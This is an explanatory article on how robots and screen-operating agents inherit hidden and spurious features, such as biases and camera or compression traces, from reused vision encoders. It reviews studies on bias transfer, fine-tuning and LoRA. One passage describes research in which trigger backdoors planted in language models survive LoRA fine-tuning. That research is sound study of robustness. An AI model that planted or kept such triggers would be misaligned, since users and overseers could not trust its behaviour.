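# Hidden features that robots and autonomous agents inherit from pretrained vision encoders

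## How pretrained vision encoders are reused in robots and agents

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the system can use. Most robots, drones and screen-operating software agents that rely on machine learning have one. Their builders usually take an encoder that another laboratory has already trained ("pretrained") on images from the web, attach it to a planner or a language model, and train the combination on their own, much smaller dataset.

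Robot teams reuse pretrained vision encoders because robot data is scarce. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a widely used open robot model, reports that even the largest robot manipulation datasets contain 100,000 to 1 million examples. Google trained SigLIP 2, an encoder released in 2025, on 40 billion image-text examples, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). A team that uses such an encoder gets a model that can already tell a mug from a bowl in most kitchens. The team also gets everything else the encoder learned in pretraining. It cannot look up what that might be, because the training data for the original SigLIP and Meta's encoder DINOv2 are not public, even though the weights are.

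### From an image to vectors

Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches together. A typical example is the SigLIP encoder in PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also takes images. The encoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. A learned linear map turns each patch's 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values into one vector, and the encoder adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. In each of the 27 layers that follow, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other patches into every patch's vector. By the last layer, the vector for a patch of blank wall also holds information about the rest of the picture.

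The encoder outputs 256 vectors of 1,152 numbers each, which together form the image's embedding. A small linear layer, the projector, then maps each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors, which is 2,304 numbers in the version that *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (2025) describes. The language model then processes the patch vectors in the same way as word vectors.

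Some systems keep a single summary vector for the whole image instead of one vector per patch. In *Theia*, Shang, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2024) compared the two options on simulated robot tasks and found that policies, which map a robot's observations to actions, did consistently better with the patch vectors.

### What pretraining rewards

The training objective determines which properties of an image the encoder records. Nearly all the encoders in use are trained with objectives from three families.

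The oldest training method is classification. Every training image carries one label from a fixed list, the network outputs a probability for each label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The network can lower this loss by using any feature that helps separate the classes, including the water under a boat. Encoding the distance from a cup to the edge of the table doesn't lower the loss, because the correct label is "cup" at any distance. The original vision transformer (ViT) learned this way.

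CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns by matching images to captions. Training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes a vector x for each image and y for each caption. For image i the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(t\, x_i \cdot y_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(t\, x_i \cdot y_j)}$$

where t is a learned scale, and a mirror-image term does the same for captions. The loss is small when an image's vector lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. SigLIP drops the competition within the batch and treats each of the N² combinations as a separate yes-or-no question, which makes training less sensitive to batch size, as *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) notes. Both objectives reward whatever helps to guess the caption: objects, places, styles, brand names, printed words. They also reward any trace that merely goes along with certain captions. Exact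 positions, which people seldom write down, earn little.

DINOv2 is trained without text. Software cuts several crops from one photo and alters their colours, and a "student" network learns to reproduce, from one crop, the output that a "teacher" network gives for another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. This training favours features that are shared by crops of the same photo but differ between photos, such as the parts, surfaces and layout of a scene. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) accordingly credits DINOv2 with fine spatial detail and geometry, and SigLIP with concepts tied to language. But crops of the same photo also share a camera, and the training objective does not distinguish properties of the scene from properties of the photograph, except where the alterations happen to destroy the photographic ones.

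The families have begun to merge, and none of them is best on every robot task. SigLIP 2, for example, combines caption matching with DINO-style self-distillation. Shang and colleagues trained policies on a real robot arm. With the encoders left unchanged, the arm opened a door in 46% of 50 trials using DINOv2 and 18% using a classification-trained ViT. In a toy cooking task, for which the team trained the encoders further, the ViT did better. The arm got as far as picking up the object in 52% of trials with the ViT and 20% with DINOv2. The ViT was also twice the size of the DINOv2 model, which may have affected the results.

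### Features, and how to test for them

An encoder turns each photo into a vector called an embedding, e. A *feature* is a property of the image that one can read from the encoder's internal activity, often as a direction in the embedding space. For example, real encoders record whether a photo was taken with a phone. If a direction represents this feature, then the further a photo's embedding lies along it, the more the photo resembles one taken with a phone.

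The standard test is a *linear probe*. The tester keeps the encoder fixed and fits only a list of weights w and a constant b, so that w·e + b is positive for phone photos and negative for the rest, then scores the probe on photos not used in the fit. With equal numbers of both sorts, guessing gives 50%. A score of 90% would mean that a single weighted sum can extract the information. But the probe might be detecting orientation or subject matter rather than the phone, since phone photos are more often upright and more often of faces. A careful tester therefore photographs the same scenes with both devices.

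A good probe score does not show that the system acts on the feature. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that linear probes easily recover the written instruction from the internal activity of robot models, but four of the five architectures gave the instruction less weight than the camera image wherever the scene alone revealed the goal. Showing that a system uses a feature requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the input or the internal activity and checking whether the output changes. Probes also find only the features that researchers thought to test for. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite internal activity as a sum of entries from a large dictionary, search for features without a list chosen in advance.

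The phone feature does no harm by itself. But suppose a warehouse trains a robot to set aside damaged parcels, and staff took nearly all the training photos of damaged parcels with phones, while a fixed camera took the other photos. The phone feature now predicts damage but has no stable connection with it, which makes it a *spurious feature* for this task. It is also a *hidden feature* if the encoder's documentation and ordinary benchmark scores do not reveal it. The two terms are independent, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the task and its data, while whether it is hidden depends on what the encoder's users can find out. A hidden feature can therefore stay harmless for years until someone trains on data in which it is spurious.

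### Three ways of reuse

In a modular robot, the encoder links names to objects. OK-Robot, a 2024 system by Peiqi Liu and colleagues, fetches objects in homes it has not trained on. The user first scans the rooms with a phone. A detector finds objects in the frames, CLIP turns each into an embedding, and the system stores the embeddings at the objects' positions in a three-dimensional map. When a user asks for a blue mug, CLIP's text encoder turns the request into an embedding, and the software picks the map entry that best matches it. A path planner then drives the robot there, and a separate network proposes a grasp. An engineer can inspect the output of every stage, including the object CLIP matched.

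A vision-language-action model (VLA) uses a single network to turn camera images into robot movements. OpenVLA sends each image through both SigLIP and DINOv2, joins the two vectors for every patch, and passes them through a projector into Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 outputs a movement in seven dimensions, choosing one of 256 values for each. These values replace the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary. The developers trained the whole model, including the encoders, on 970,000 recordings of real robots. Because the model maps images directly to movements, a hidden feature in the embedding can affect what the robot does without appearing in a label that a person could read.

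Software agents work from screenshots. Developers build such agents with Qwen3-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba. A program sends the model a screenshot and a task, the model writes the next click or keystroke as text, and the program carries it out and takes a new screenshot. Qwen3-VL cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and merges each 2 × 2 group into one vector, which covers 32 × 32 pixels, roughly one icon. An image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 784 vectors by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also feeds vectors from several depths of the encoder into the language model, so features from the middle of the encoder can reach the language model without passing through the encoder's later layers.

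### Which encoders sit in which robot models

The main VLAs of 2025 and 2026 draw on very few encoders.

| Robot model | Encoder | Came by way of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Prismatic-7B |
| SmolVLA (2025) | SigLIP | SmolVLM2 |
| π0.5 (2025) | SigLIP | PaliGemma |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | SigLIP 2 | Eagle-2 |
| π0.7 (2026) | SigLIP | Gemma 3 |
| GR00T N1.7 (2026) | SigLIP 2 | Qwen3-VL, then Cosmos-Reason2 |

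The right-hand column shows that robot teams mostly choose a VLM, and the encoder comes with it. *π0.7* (2026) describes the newest Physical Intelligence model in the table, which takes its 400-million-parameter encoder from Google's Gemma 3. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), that encoder is a SigLIP variant, which Google adapted with visual-assistant data and then shared across three model sizes. NVIDIA's humanoid-robot models began with SigLIP 2, as *GR00T N1* (2025) states. The latest version, GR00T N1.7, uses Cosmos-Reason2-2B as its backbone (NVIDIA, 2026). The model page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists Qwen3-VL-2B as its base, and Alibaba started the Qwen3-VL encoder from Google's published SigLIP 2 weights. Neither Alibaba nor NVIDIA replaced the encoder, so a fault in SigLIP 2 could reach the robot if it survived further training at both companies.

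Many smaller VLAs use much the same encoders. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists RDT-1B and ForceVLA with SigLIP, DeeR-VLA and RationalVLA with CLIP, and GraspVLA and UniVLA with OpenVLA's pair of encoders. InternVL3.5, a Chinese VLM family, is an exception and has its own encoder (*On the Limits of Scale*, 2026). Models listed with the same encoder may still have different encoder weights, because some teams train the encoder further.

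Few teams seem to have tested their choice of encoder. Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, note that SmolVLA, π0.5 and OpenVLA all came without published comparisons of other encoders on the released model. They ran their own comparison, fitting four encoders into SmolVLA and π0.5 and training only a new projector. SigLIP gave the lowest error in predicted movements on SmolVLA. On π0.5, a small DINOv2 had slightly lower error in one set of tasks (0.0256 against 0.0267), and the other set was close to a tie. The results show that the encoder with the lowest error on a small model may not have the lowest on a large one, but they don't show which encoder makes a better robot, because no real or simulated robot carried out the movements.

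A few recent models have no separate vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 takes pixel patches directly, unlike the other versions. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) describes NEO-VLA, a robot model that does the same and outperformed encoder-based counterparts in controlled comparisons.

### Frozen, partly frozen and fine-tuned

A team that reuses an encoder can either freeze it, leaving its weights unchanged while training the parts built on it, or fine-tune it, training its weights further on the new task. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that freezing the encoder in ordinary VLMs causes essentially no loss of quality.

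Freezing the pretrained vision encoder can make a robot policy much less successful. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned several vision-language models into robot policies, once training everything and once with the encoder frozen. On SimplerEnv-Bridge, a simulated set of tabletop tasks such as picking up a carrot, freezing cut the success rate of the PaliGemma policy from 55.25% to 13.25% and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46.75% to 25.50%. To check whether this was only because the simulator's images look unlike web photos, they gave Qwen3-VL-4B extra training on real photographs, with robot movements as the answers, and then built a policy on it with the encoder frozen. The success rate was 27.6% without the extra training, 28.0% when that training left the encoder unchanged, and 45.7% when it included the encoder. So the pretrained embeddings lacked something that control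 needs, even for real images. *OpenVLA* also found fine-tuning the encoder crucial, and suspected that the pretrained features lacked spatial detail.

The effect of fine-tuning the encoder varies. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) reports 32.6% success with a frozen DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and 55.6% with the same encoder fine-tuned. Every fine-tuned encoder in that comparison scored between 51.8% and 55.6%, whatever its origin. In the drawer-opening test by Shang and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the ViT from 45% to 85% but lowered DINOv2 from 35% to 20%. Some well-known models, including SmolVLA, still keep the encoder frozen, as *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) notes.

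Fine-tuning degrades some of what an encoder learned in pretraining, and partial freezing tries to prevent this. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to encoders before and after robot training and found that the probes identified ordinary object classes less accurately afterward. To prevent this, they used two encoders side by side, one frozen and one trainable, and joined their outputs. This change alone raised OpenVLA's success rate in simulation from 35.03% to 55.55%.

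A frozen encoder still computes every feature it learned in pretraining, including hidden ones, and so does the frozen half of a pair. Full fine-tuning may or may not remove a hidden feature, because it changes the weights in whatever way lowers the error on the robot data. If the phone feature doesn't affect that error, training has no specific tendency to remove it. If the feature lowers the error, as with the parcels, training will tend to strengthen it.

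### Why an ordinary benchmark misses a spurious feature

Suppose the warehouse has 10,000 photos, half of them of damaged parcels, and phones took 95% of the damaged half and 5% of the intact half. A classifier that only detects whether a phone took the photo is right 95% of the time. If the warehouse sets aside 2,000 photos at random for testing, as most benchmarks do, the classifier scores about 95% again because the proportions are roughly the same. A larger test set would only measure the same figure more precisely. At another depot, where half the parcels are also damaged but staff photograph all of them with a phone, the classifier calls every parcel damaged and is right half the time.

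A test exposes the feature when it breaks the accidental connection. Grover and colleagues ran two versions of an improved OpenVLA, with and without the extra frozen encoder. In scenes that closely matched the training data, the two scored almost the same, at 78.46% and 78.17%. With new backgrounds, lighting, textures and camera positions, they scored 76.6% and 73.1%, a modest gap that the matched test did not reveal. Grant and colleagues describe a starker case, in which VLAs that succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, fail when an object moves by a few centimetres.

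A failure of that kind may not come from the encoder. If an object was always in the same place in the robot data, a policy could learn the place instead of the object, no matter how good its embeddings were. Attributing the failure to the encoder requires a *three-part test of inheritance*: the encoder has the fault, a comparable system trained without that encoder lacks it, and the system built on the encoder shows it. The comparison system is often the hardest part to find, because many of the obvious candidates also use SigLIP.

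## Whether a bias survives retraining: the yellow square experiments

One way to get a fair comparison system is to train the encoder twice, once with a deliberate fault and once without. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, did this by pasting a small yellow square onto some of the dog photos in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos in 1,000 classes, and leaving the labels correct. A network trained on these photos can learn to treat a yellow square as a sign of a dog. The researchers then retrained the network on other tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers or food, with no squares in the new photos, and checked whether a square still caused errors.

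Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters over the image instead of comparing patches through attention. Its last layer classifies the image, and the layers before it form the encoder.

To measure the effect, Salman and colleagues used the *attack success rate* (ASR), a term from research on deliberate tampering:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \mid C(x) = y\,]$$

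Here x is a photo, y its correct label, C the classifier, and T the operation that adds the square. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test photos correctly, then mislabels 180 of those 900 once the square is added. The ASR is 180/900, or 20%. A network that never saw the square in training won't necessarily score 0%, because the square covers part of the photo. The evidence of inheritance is therefore the difference in ASR between the network pretrained with squares and its clean twin.

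### Why training can leave an old weight untouched

A linear classifier shows how a bias can survive retraining. It gives an image x the score w·x, and the function σ turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient for a new image x_i with label y_i is

$$\nabla \ell = (\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i)\, x_i$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so each training step adds some multiple of a training image to the weights. After any number of steps,

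$$w = w_{\text{source}} + \sum_i c_i x_i$$

for some numbers c_i. The change in the weights lies in the *span* of the new images, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Now take a direction v at right angles to every new image, so that x_i·v = 0 for all of them. Then w·v = w_source·v, and the classifier responds to v exactly as it did before retraining.

Suppose the source weights are (1, 3) and the second coordinate of every new image is 0. One new image is (2, 0), whose correct label is 0. The source weights give it a score of 2, or a probability of 0.88 for the wrong label. The gradient is 0.88 × (2, 0) = (1.76, 0), and one step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to (0.12, 3). If later steps lower the first weight to −1, the image scores −2 and the classifier correctly chooses label 0. But a trigger that adds 1 to the second coordinate still raises the score by 3, as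 it did before retraining. It turns the image into (2, 1), which scores −2 + 3 = 1, and the classifier switches to label 1.

Training on a small dataset leaves the weights unchanged in many such directions, because n images span at most n dimensions. A colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so for a linear classifier on raw pixels, 1,000 new photos leave at least 149,528 dimensions in which the weights cannot change.

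Weight decay, a common addition to training, would change this result. At every step it multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below 1, whatever the data contain. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.01, that number is 0.9999. The weight of 3 would shrink to 2.71 after 1,000 steps and to 1.10 after 10,000. Weight decay also shrinks the weights used in the new task, but the gradient keeps restoring them. Weight decay therefore eventually removes an unused bias, though a short round of fine-tuning may end long before that.

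The derivation applies only loosely to deep networks. If the encoder is frozen, the square shifts the embedding as before, but the new last layer starts from random weights, so it has no stored link between squares and dogs. The layer will still react if the shift overlaps with features it has learned to use. For example, if the square makes an embedding more dog-like, a classifier of pet breeds may well respond. When all layers train, a weight change that helps with one photo also alters how the network processes others, so the response to the square can change even though no new photo contains one.

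### Results for frozen and fully fine-tuned networks

With a frozen encoder, the square caused extra errors on every new task that Salman and colleagues tried. After they fine-tuned all the layers, it still caused extra errors on every task, but fewer. They repeated the experiment with other standard architectures, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, as the new task. The bias again carried over when the encoders were frozen, but after full fine-tuning the square affected every other architecture less than it affected ResNet-18. The main results may therefore overstate how much of the bias survives full fine-tuning in other networks.

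Putting squares on more dog photos made the original network more sensitive to the squares, but it did not consistently make the retrained network more sensitive. The bias carried over even when only a small share of the photos had squares. A team therefore cannot use the strength of the encoder's bias alone to estimate how much bias its system will inherit.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding squares to the new training photos at random, equally often in every class. In the linear example, this would give the new images a second coordinate unrelated to the label, and training would push the weight of 3 towards zero. The method worked when all the layers could change. With a frozen encoder, it did not fully remove the bias, presumably because the last layer can only reweight the features it receives, and the square may affect features that the task needs.

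### Natural biases

Yellow squares don't normally appear in photos of dogs, so Salman and colleagues also studied biases that occur in ordinary photo collections. They selected photos from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, so that dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. A network trained on these photos tended to classify a photo as "dog" when a person was present. They then retrained it on 485 dogs and 485 cats, with no people in any photo. The network remained highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether the researchers froze the encoder or trained every layer.

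For faces, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The source network learned to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, with the proportions reversed for the young. They then retrained it on 10,000 other faces, half of them old and half young. One version of this dataset contained only women, another 20% men, and a third equal numbers of men and women. After retraining on any of the three, the network was more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced faces, even when all layers were retrained. In the square experiments, full fine-tuning on balanced data had removed the network's sensitivity to the square, but here it did not remove the added sensitivity to gender. One possible reason is that the visible signs of age and gender overlap, so a network cannot simply learn to ignore one of them.

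In both earlier experiments, the researchers strengthened the correlation by selecting photos. The last experiment used ImageNet as it is. A network trained on ImageNet tends to predict "tennis ball" when a photo is overlaid with a round yellow shape, and "chain-link fence" when it is overlaid with a chain pattern. CIFAR-10 has neither class. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, added the same overlays to the test photos, and found that its predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch spread its predictions almost evenly over the ten classes, as it should. The researchers found the same pattern with overlaid hats on CIFAR-10, and with fences or tennis balls on other datasets, including birds and indoor and outdoor scenes.

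### The three-part test of inheritance

The CIFAR-10 experiment meets all three conditions of the test. The ImageNet network reacted to fences, so the fault existed before fine-tuning. The network trained from scratch did not react to them, so the cause was not the CIFAR-10 photos or the test itself. The fine-tuned network did react to them, and an encoder's fault matters to the user only if it affects the finished system.

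Whether a bias can be blamed on pretraining can depend on which system is used for comparison. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examined how far classifiers rely on where things are in an image. Vision transformers acquired some position bias from pretraining on ImageNet, and it carried over to new tasks. But models trained from scratch on those tasks had slightly more of it, so doing without the pretrained encoder would not have reduced the bias.

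A network trained from scratch is an imperfect baseline because, on a small dataset, it is usually less accurate and so differs in more than the bias. An otherwise identical encoder without the fault is a better baseline, but a robotics laboratory cannot train one for SigLIP without SigLIP's training data. In practice, laboratories will often use a different pretrained encoder, after checking that it lacks the fault.

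### When new data overwrite the bias

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They pretrained a ResNet50 network to tell men from women in CelebA, so that its features would carry a lot of information about gender. Three control networks learned to detect hats, bangs or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 photos to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as eyeglasses or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the attribute whom the classifier marks as having it.

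The gender network ended up more biased than the most biased control for 4 of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags). The network was more likely to inherit bias when the new data also linked the attribute to gender, and when the attribute was harder to detect than gender. The gap between the gender network and the control closed with enough photos, at about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

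More data did not always help. In one test, Wang and Russakovsky chose COCO photos in which the objects strongly predicted the person's gender. Increasing the number of photos from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the gap between the gender network and the control. The researchers suspect that the network kept learning the correlation because it was so useful in these photos.

Changing the mix of photos was more effective. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an encoder pretrained with MoCo, a method that uses no labels, on photos in which women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. False positive rates differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the difference to 27 points, with no loss in accuracy as measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). At 40%, the difference was 5 points and the area was 0.85. A team that cannot collect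 more photos can give the existing ones different weights, which reduced the difference from 45 points to 34 at a share of 30% and to 17 at 40%. These figures include bias learned from the fine-tuning photos as well as bias inherited from the encoder, so they show that changing the mix reduces bias but not how much of the bias came from pretraining.

The same approach helped with objects that an encoder had rarely seen. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 128 photos, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection of household objects, recognised 8.4% of the objects in that collection. A network pretrained on more diverse photos recognised 13.1%. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the collection's share of the 128 photos to 20%, the ImageNet network recognised 21.7%.

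### Why the two papers differ

Wang and Russakovsky, who never froze the encoder, attribute the disagreement to Salman and colleagues freezing it in many experiments. Freezing explains the result with randomly added squares, which removed the bias unless the encoder was frozen. But it cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the fence, tennis ball and gender biases all survived full fine-tuning.

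The new datasets also differ in content. Every CelebA photo shows a face, so a few thousand photos can change how the network uses the features that encode gender. CIFAR-10 has no fence class and few if any chain patterns, so training on it has little effect on the network's response to fences and chain patterns, much as in the linear example. More CIFAR-10 images would probably not help. The most worrying features in a reused encoder are therefore those that never vary in the new data, and a small robot dataset is likely to have many of them.

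The age experiment is harder to reconcile because its new data did contain 10,000 balanced faces. However, the tasks differed. The source network of Salman and colleagues had already learned to use gender as a shortcut for age, and they retrained it on the same task. Wang and Russakovsky's gender network had learned about gender but had never linked it to eye bags or earrings. Wang and Russakovsky also left out the attribute "young", for which Salman and colleagues found a lasting bias, because it looks different in men and women.

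### Larger encoders and lightweight adapters

Both papers used ResNets, which are many times smaller than the 400-million-parameter encoder in π0.7. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover larger and newer encoders, but few include every part of the inheritance test.

An encoder's biases carry through to its outputs if nobody retrains anything. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared social biases in the embeddings of CLIP-type models with biases in the images and captions that the same models retrieved, and found that they were correlated. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten CLIP encoders with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, and trained a small network to connect each one to a language model. They kept the encoders and the language model frozen. The finished systems answered questions about images and wrote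 captions. Unlike the first study, this one found no statistically significant correlation between the encoders' bias and the finished systems' bias in any of 28 comparisons. The strongest correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

Ramos and colleagues argue that the connecting networks all learn to produce what the same language model expects, so the differences between encoders fade. The average similarity between the ten sets of embeddings rose from 0.940 before the connecting network to 0.994 after it (1 means identical). But with only ten encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. If all ten CLIP models share a bias, every finished system could also inherit it equally, and the correlation would still be near zero. The experiment suggests that picking a less biased CLIP model won't reliably give a less biased system, but it doesn't rule out inheritance because it had no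 comparison system without CLIP.

Editing frozen embeddings gives more direct evidence that the information in them can affect a model's output. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers to diagnose chest X-rays from the embeddings of DINOv2 and two medical encoders. They then removed from the embeddings everything a linear classifier could use to predict a patient's sex, race or age. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in the underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients whom a classifier labels healthy. So some of the demographic information had been affecting diagnoses, but the classifiers may have learned to use it from the X-ray data.

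Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove a feature from a vision transformer either. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied one of an ImageNet-trained model's 144 attention heads, the components that weight image patches. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, this head gave far more weight to the corner where hospitals stamp text than to the lungs. After they fine-tuned all 12 layers on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of the 123. However, when they switched off the head in a separate fine-tuned classifier, the diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. They suspect that other heads carry the same information. Alternatively, the classifier may hardly use the text, in which case the head's behaviour survived fine-tuning but did no harm.

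Training aimed at a known problem has worked better. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders for microscope images of tissue to make them less sensitive to the scanner and the stain. The encoders' average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on an index that measures how far tissue type outweighs hospital in the embeddings. Before fine-tuning, one encoder, Phikon-v2, grouped images from five hospitals by hospital. Afterward it grouped them by whether they showed cancer, although none of the five hospitals had supplied training images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains for every encoder it tested, though the confidence scores of several became less reliable. Researchers have to know about an unwanted feature before they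 can use this kind of training against it.

Many teams now adapt large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. For a d × d weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + sBA, where B is a d × r matrix, A is r × d, s is a scale, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 768 and r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

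LoRA leaves more of the encoder intact than full fine-tuning. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images or pet photos and tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of images from 100 everyday classes. CLIP's accuracy was 60.22% before fine-tuning. After training on satellite images, it averaged 45.13% with LoRA and 11.28% with full fine-tuning. After training on pet photos, it averaged 58.01% with LoRA and 8.54% with full fine-tuning. Some LoRA runs kept their old abilities because they had barely learned the new task. But the best LoRA setting was slightly more accurate on pets than the best full fine-tuning setting (91.91% against 91.20%) and still scored 51.91% on CIFAR-100. Hidden features presumably survive along with the useful ones, though Xia did not test for them.

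Direct evidence on planted features comes from language models. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, planted trigger words or sentences in three pretrained language models and then fine-tuned the models on clean text. After LoRA, between 84% and 100% of inputs with a trigger still got the planted answer. Full fine-tuning gave anything from 9% to 100%, depending on the model, trigger and task. For a simplified linear model, Luong and Chen proved that LoRA overrides the trigger if its scale s exceeds

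$$s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

where σ_pre and σ_Δ are the most that the pretrained weights and the correction BA can stretch a vector, ρ_bd is the strength of the trigger's effect, and ρ_eff is how much more the correction responds to the task than to the trigger. In the models they measured, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre, so the required scale was out of reach.

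In the two-weight example, training on the new task overrides the hidden feature if it pushes the first weight from −1 to −2. The image (2, 0) then scores −4, and a trigger that adds 3 no longer changes the label, even though the weight of 3 is still there. LoRA corrections are usually too weak to override features this way, so a team that adapts a vision encoder with LoRA should expect most of the encoder's hidden features to remain unless a test shows otherwise.

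## Camera and compression traces that encoders pick up

Some features that survive in a reused encoder record how a photo was made rather than what it shows. JPEG compression, for example, rounds off fine detail in every block of 8 × 8 pixels and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. People rarely see a difference at high quality settings, but the embeddings of many encoders still reveal which setting was used.

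In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders for traces of the camera and its settings (acquisition) and of the processing that software later applies to the file. Of these encoders, 24 were trained with captions (versions of CLIP and SigLIP), 11 with class labels, and 12 on images alone, including DINOv2.

### Compression, sharpening and resizing

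Ramos and colleagues processed each ImageNet training photo with a randomly chosen setting, then fitted a linear probe to identify that setting from the embedding. The six JPEG settings combined quality 75, 85 or 95 with full or reduced colour resolution. Guessing would give 16.7% accuracy, but probes on the best caption-trained encoders exceeded 80%. They also exceeded 80% when identifying three levels of sharpening and three image sizes (original, halved and doubled), where guessing would give 33.3%. The traces survived even though each encoder's standard preparation resizes every photo again, usually to a few hundred pixels across.

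The interpolation method, the formula for computing new pixels during resizing, was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Encoders trained on images alone generally scored lowest on all four tests. Some encoders trained on class labels scored high, mainly those built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, so training on captions is not the only way encoders come to pick up these traces.

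### Which camera took the photo

Camera traces are harder to isolate, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photos from Flickr, along with the camera settings stored in the files, and kept each photographer's work in either the training or the test set. They then masked the central 90% of every photo, which reduced the encoders' accuracy at recognising ImageNet classes almost to the level of guessing. Most caption-trained encoders could still tell smartphone photos from those taken with other cameras more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

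In a later version of the paper, Ramos and colleagues changed the masking so that every encoder received the same crop. All the caption-trained encoders then identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11.1% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. But the differences between training methods were smaller than for compression, and encoders trained on images alone did best on some camera settings.

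In a further test, without a probe, the researchers found the ten photos with the most similar embeddings to each unmasked photo and counted how many came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0% for a large CLIP model, 54.1% for DINOv2 and 59.0% for SigLIP, the usual choice in robot models. Part of the clustering may reflect what people photograph with phones, though all three encoders processed the same photos.

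To remove differences in content, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and without flash. Each encoder then had to pick out a photo's partner from among other photos. Every encoder did worse when those other photos came from the same type of camera as the photo being matched, and some fell from almost perfect accuracy to below 85%. The drop was largest for caption-trained encoders. Because the phones were mostly much newer than the cameras, the trace may reflect the device's age as well as its type.

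### When a trace changes the answer

To test whether the traces affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a photo by finding the most similar photos in a labelled reference set. They varied which reference photos had the same compression as the test photo.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first measures shape, with 1 for a typical mug and 0 for a typical bowl. The second measures compression, with 0 for light and 0.5 for heavy. A heavily compressed test photo of a bowl-like mug has the embedding (0.6, 0.5), and the classifier gives it the label of the nearest reference image. The reference set has one typical mug and one typical bowl. If both are heavily compressed, the distances are 0.4 to the mug and 0.6 to the bowl, and the classifier correctly labels the photo "mug". If only the bowl is heavily compressed, the distance to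 the mug grows to √(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.64, and the classifier labels the photo "bowl".

| Reference photos compressed like the test photo | Distance to mug | Distance to bowl | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.40 | 0.60 | Mug |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.78 | Mug |
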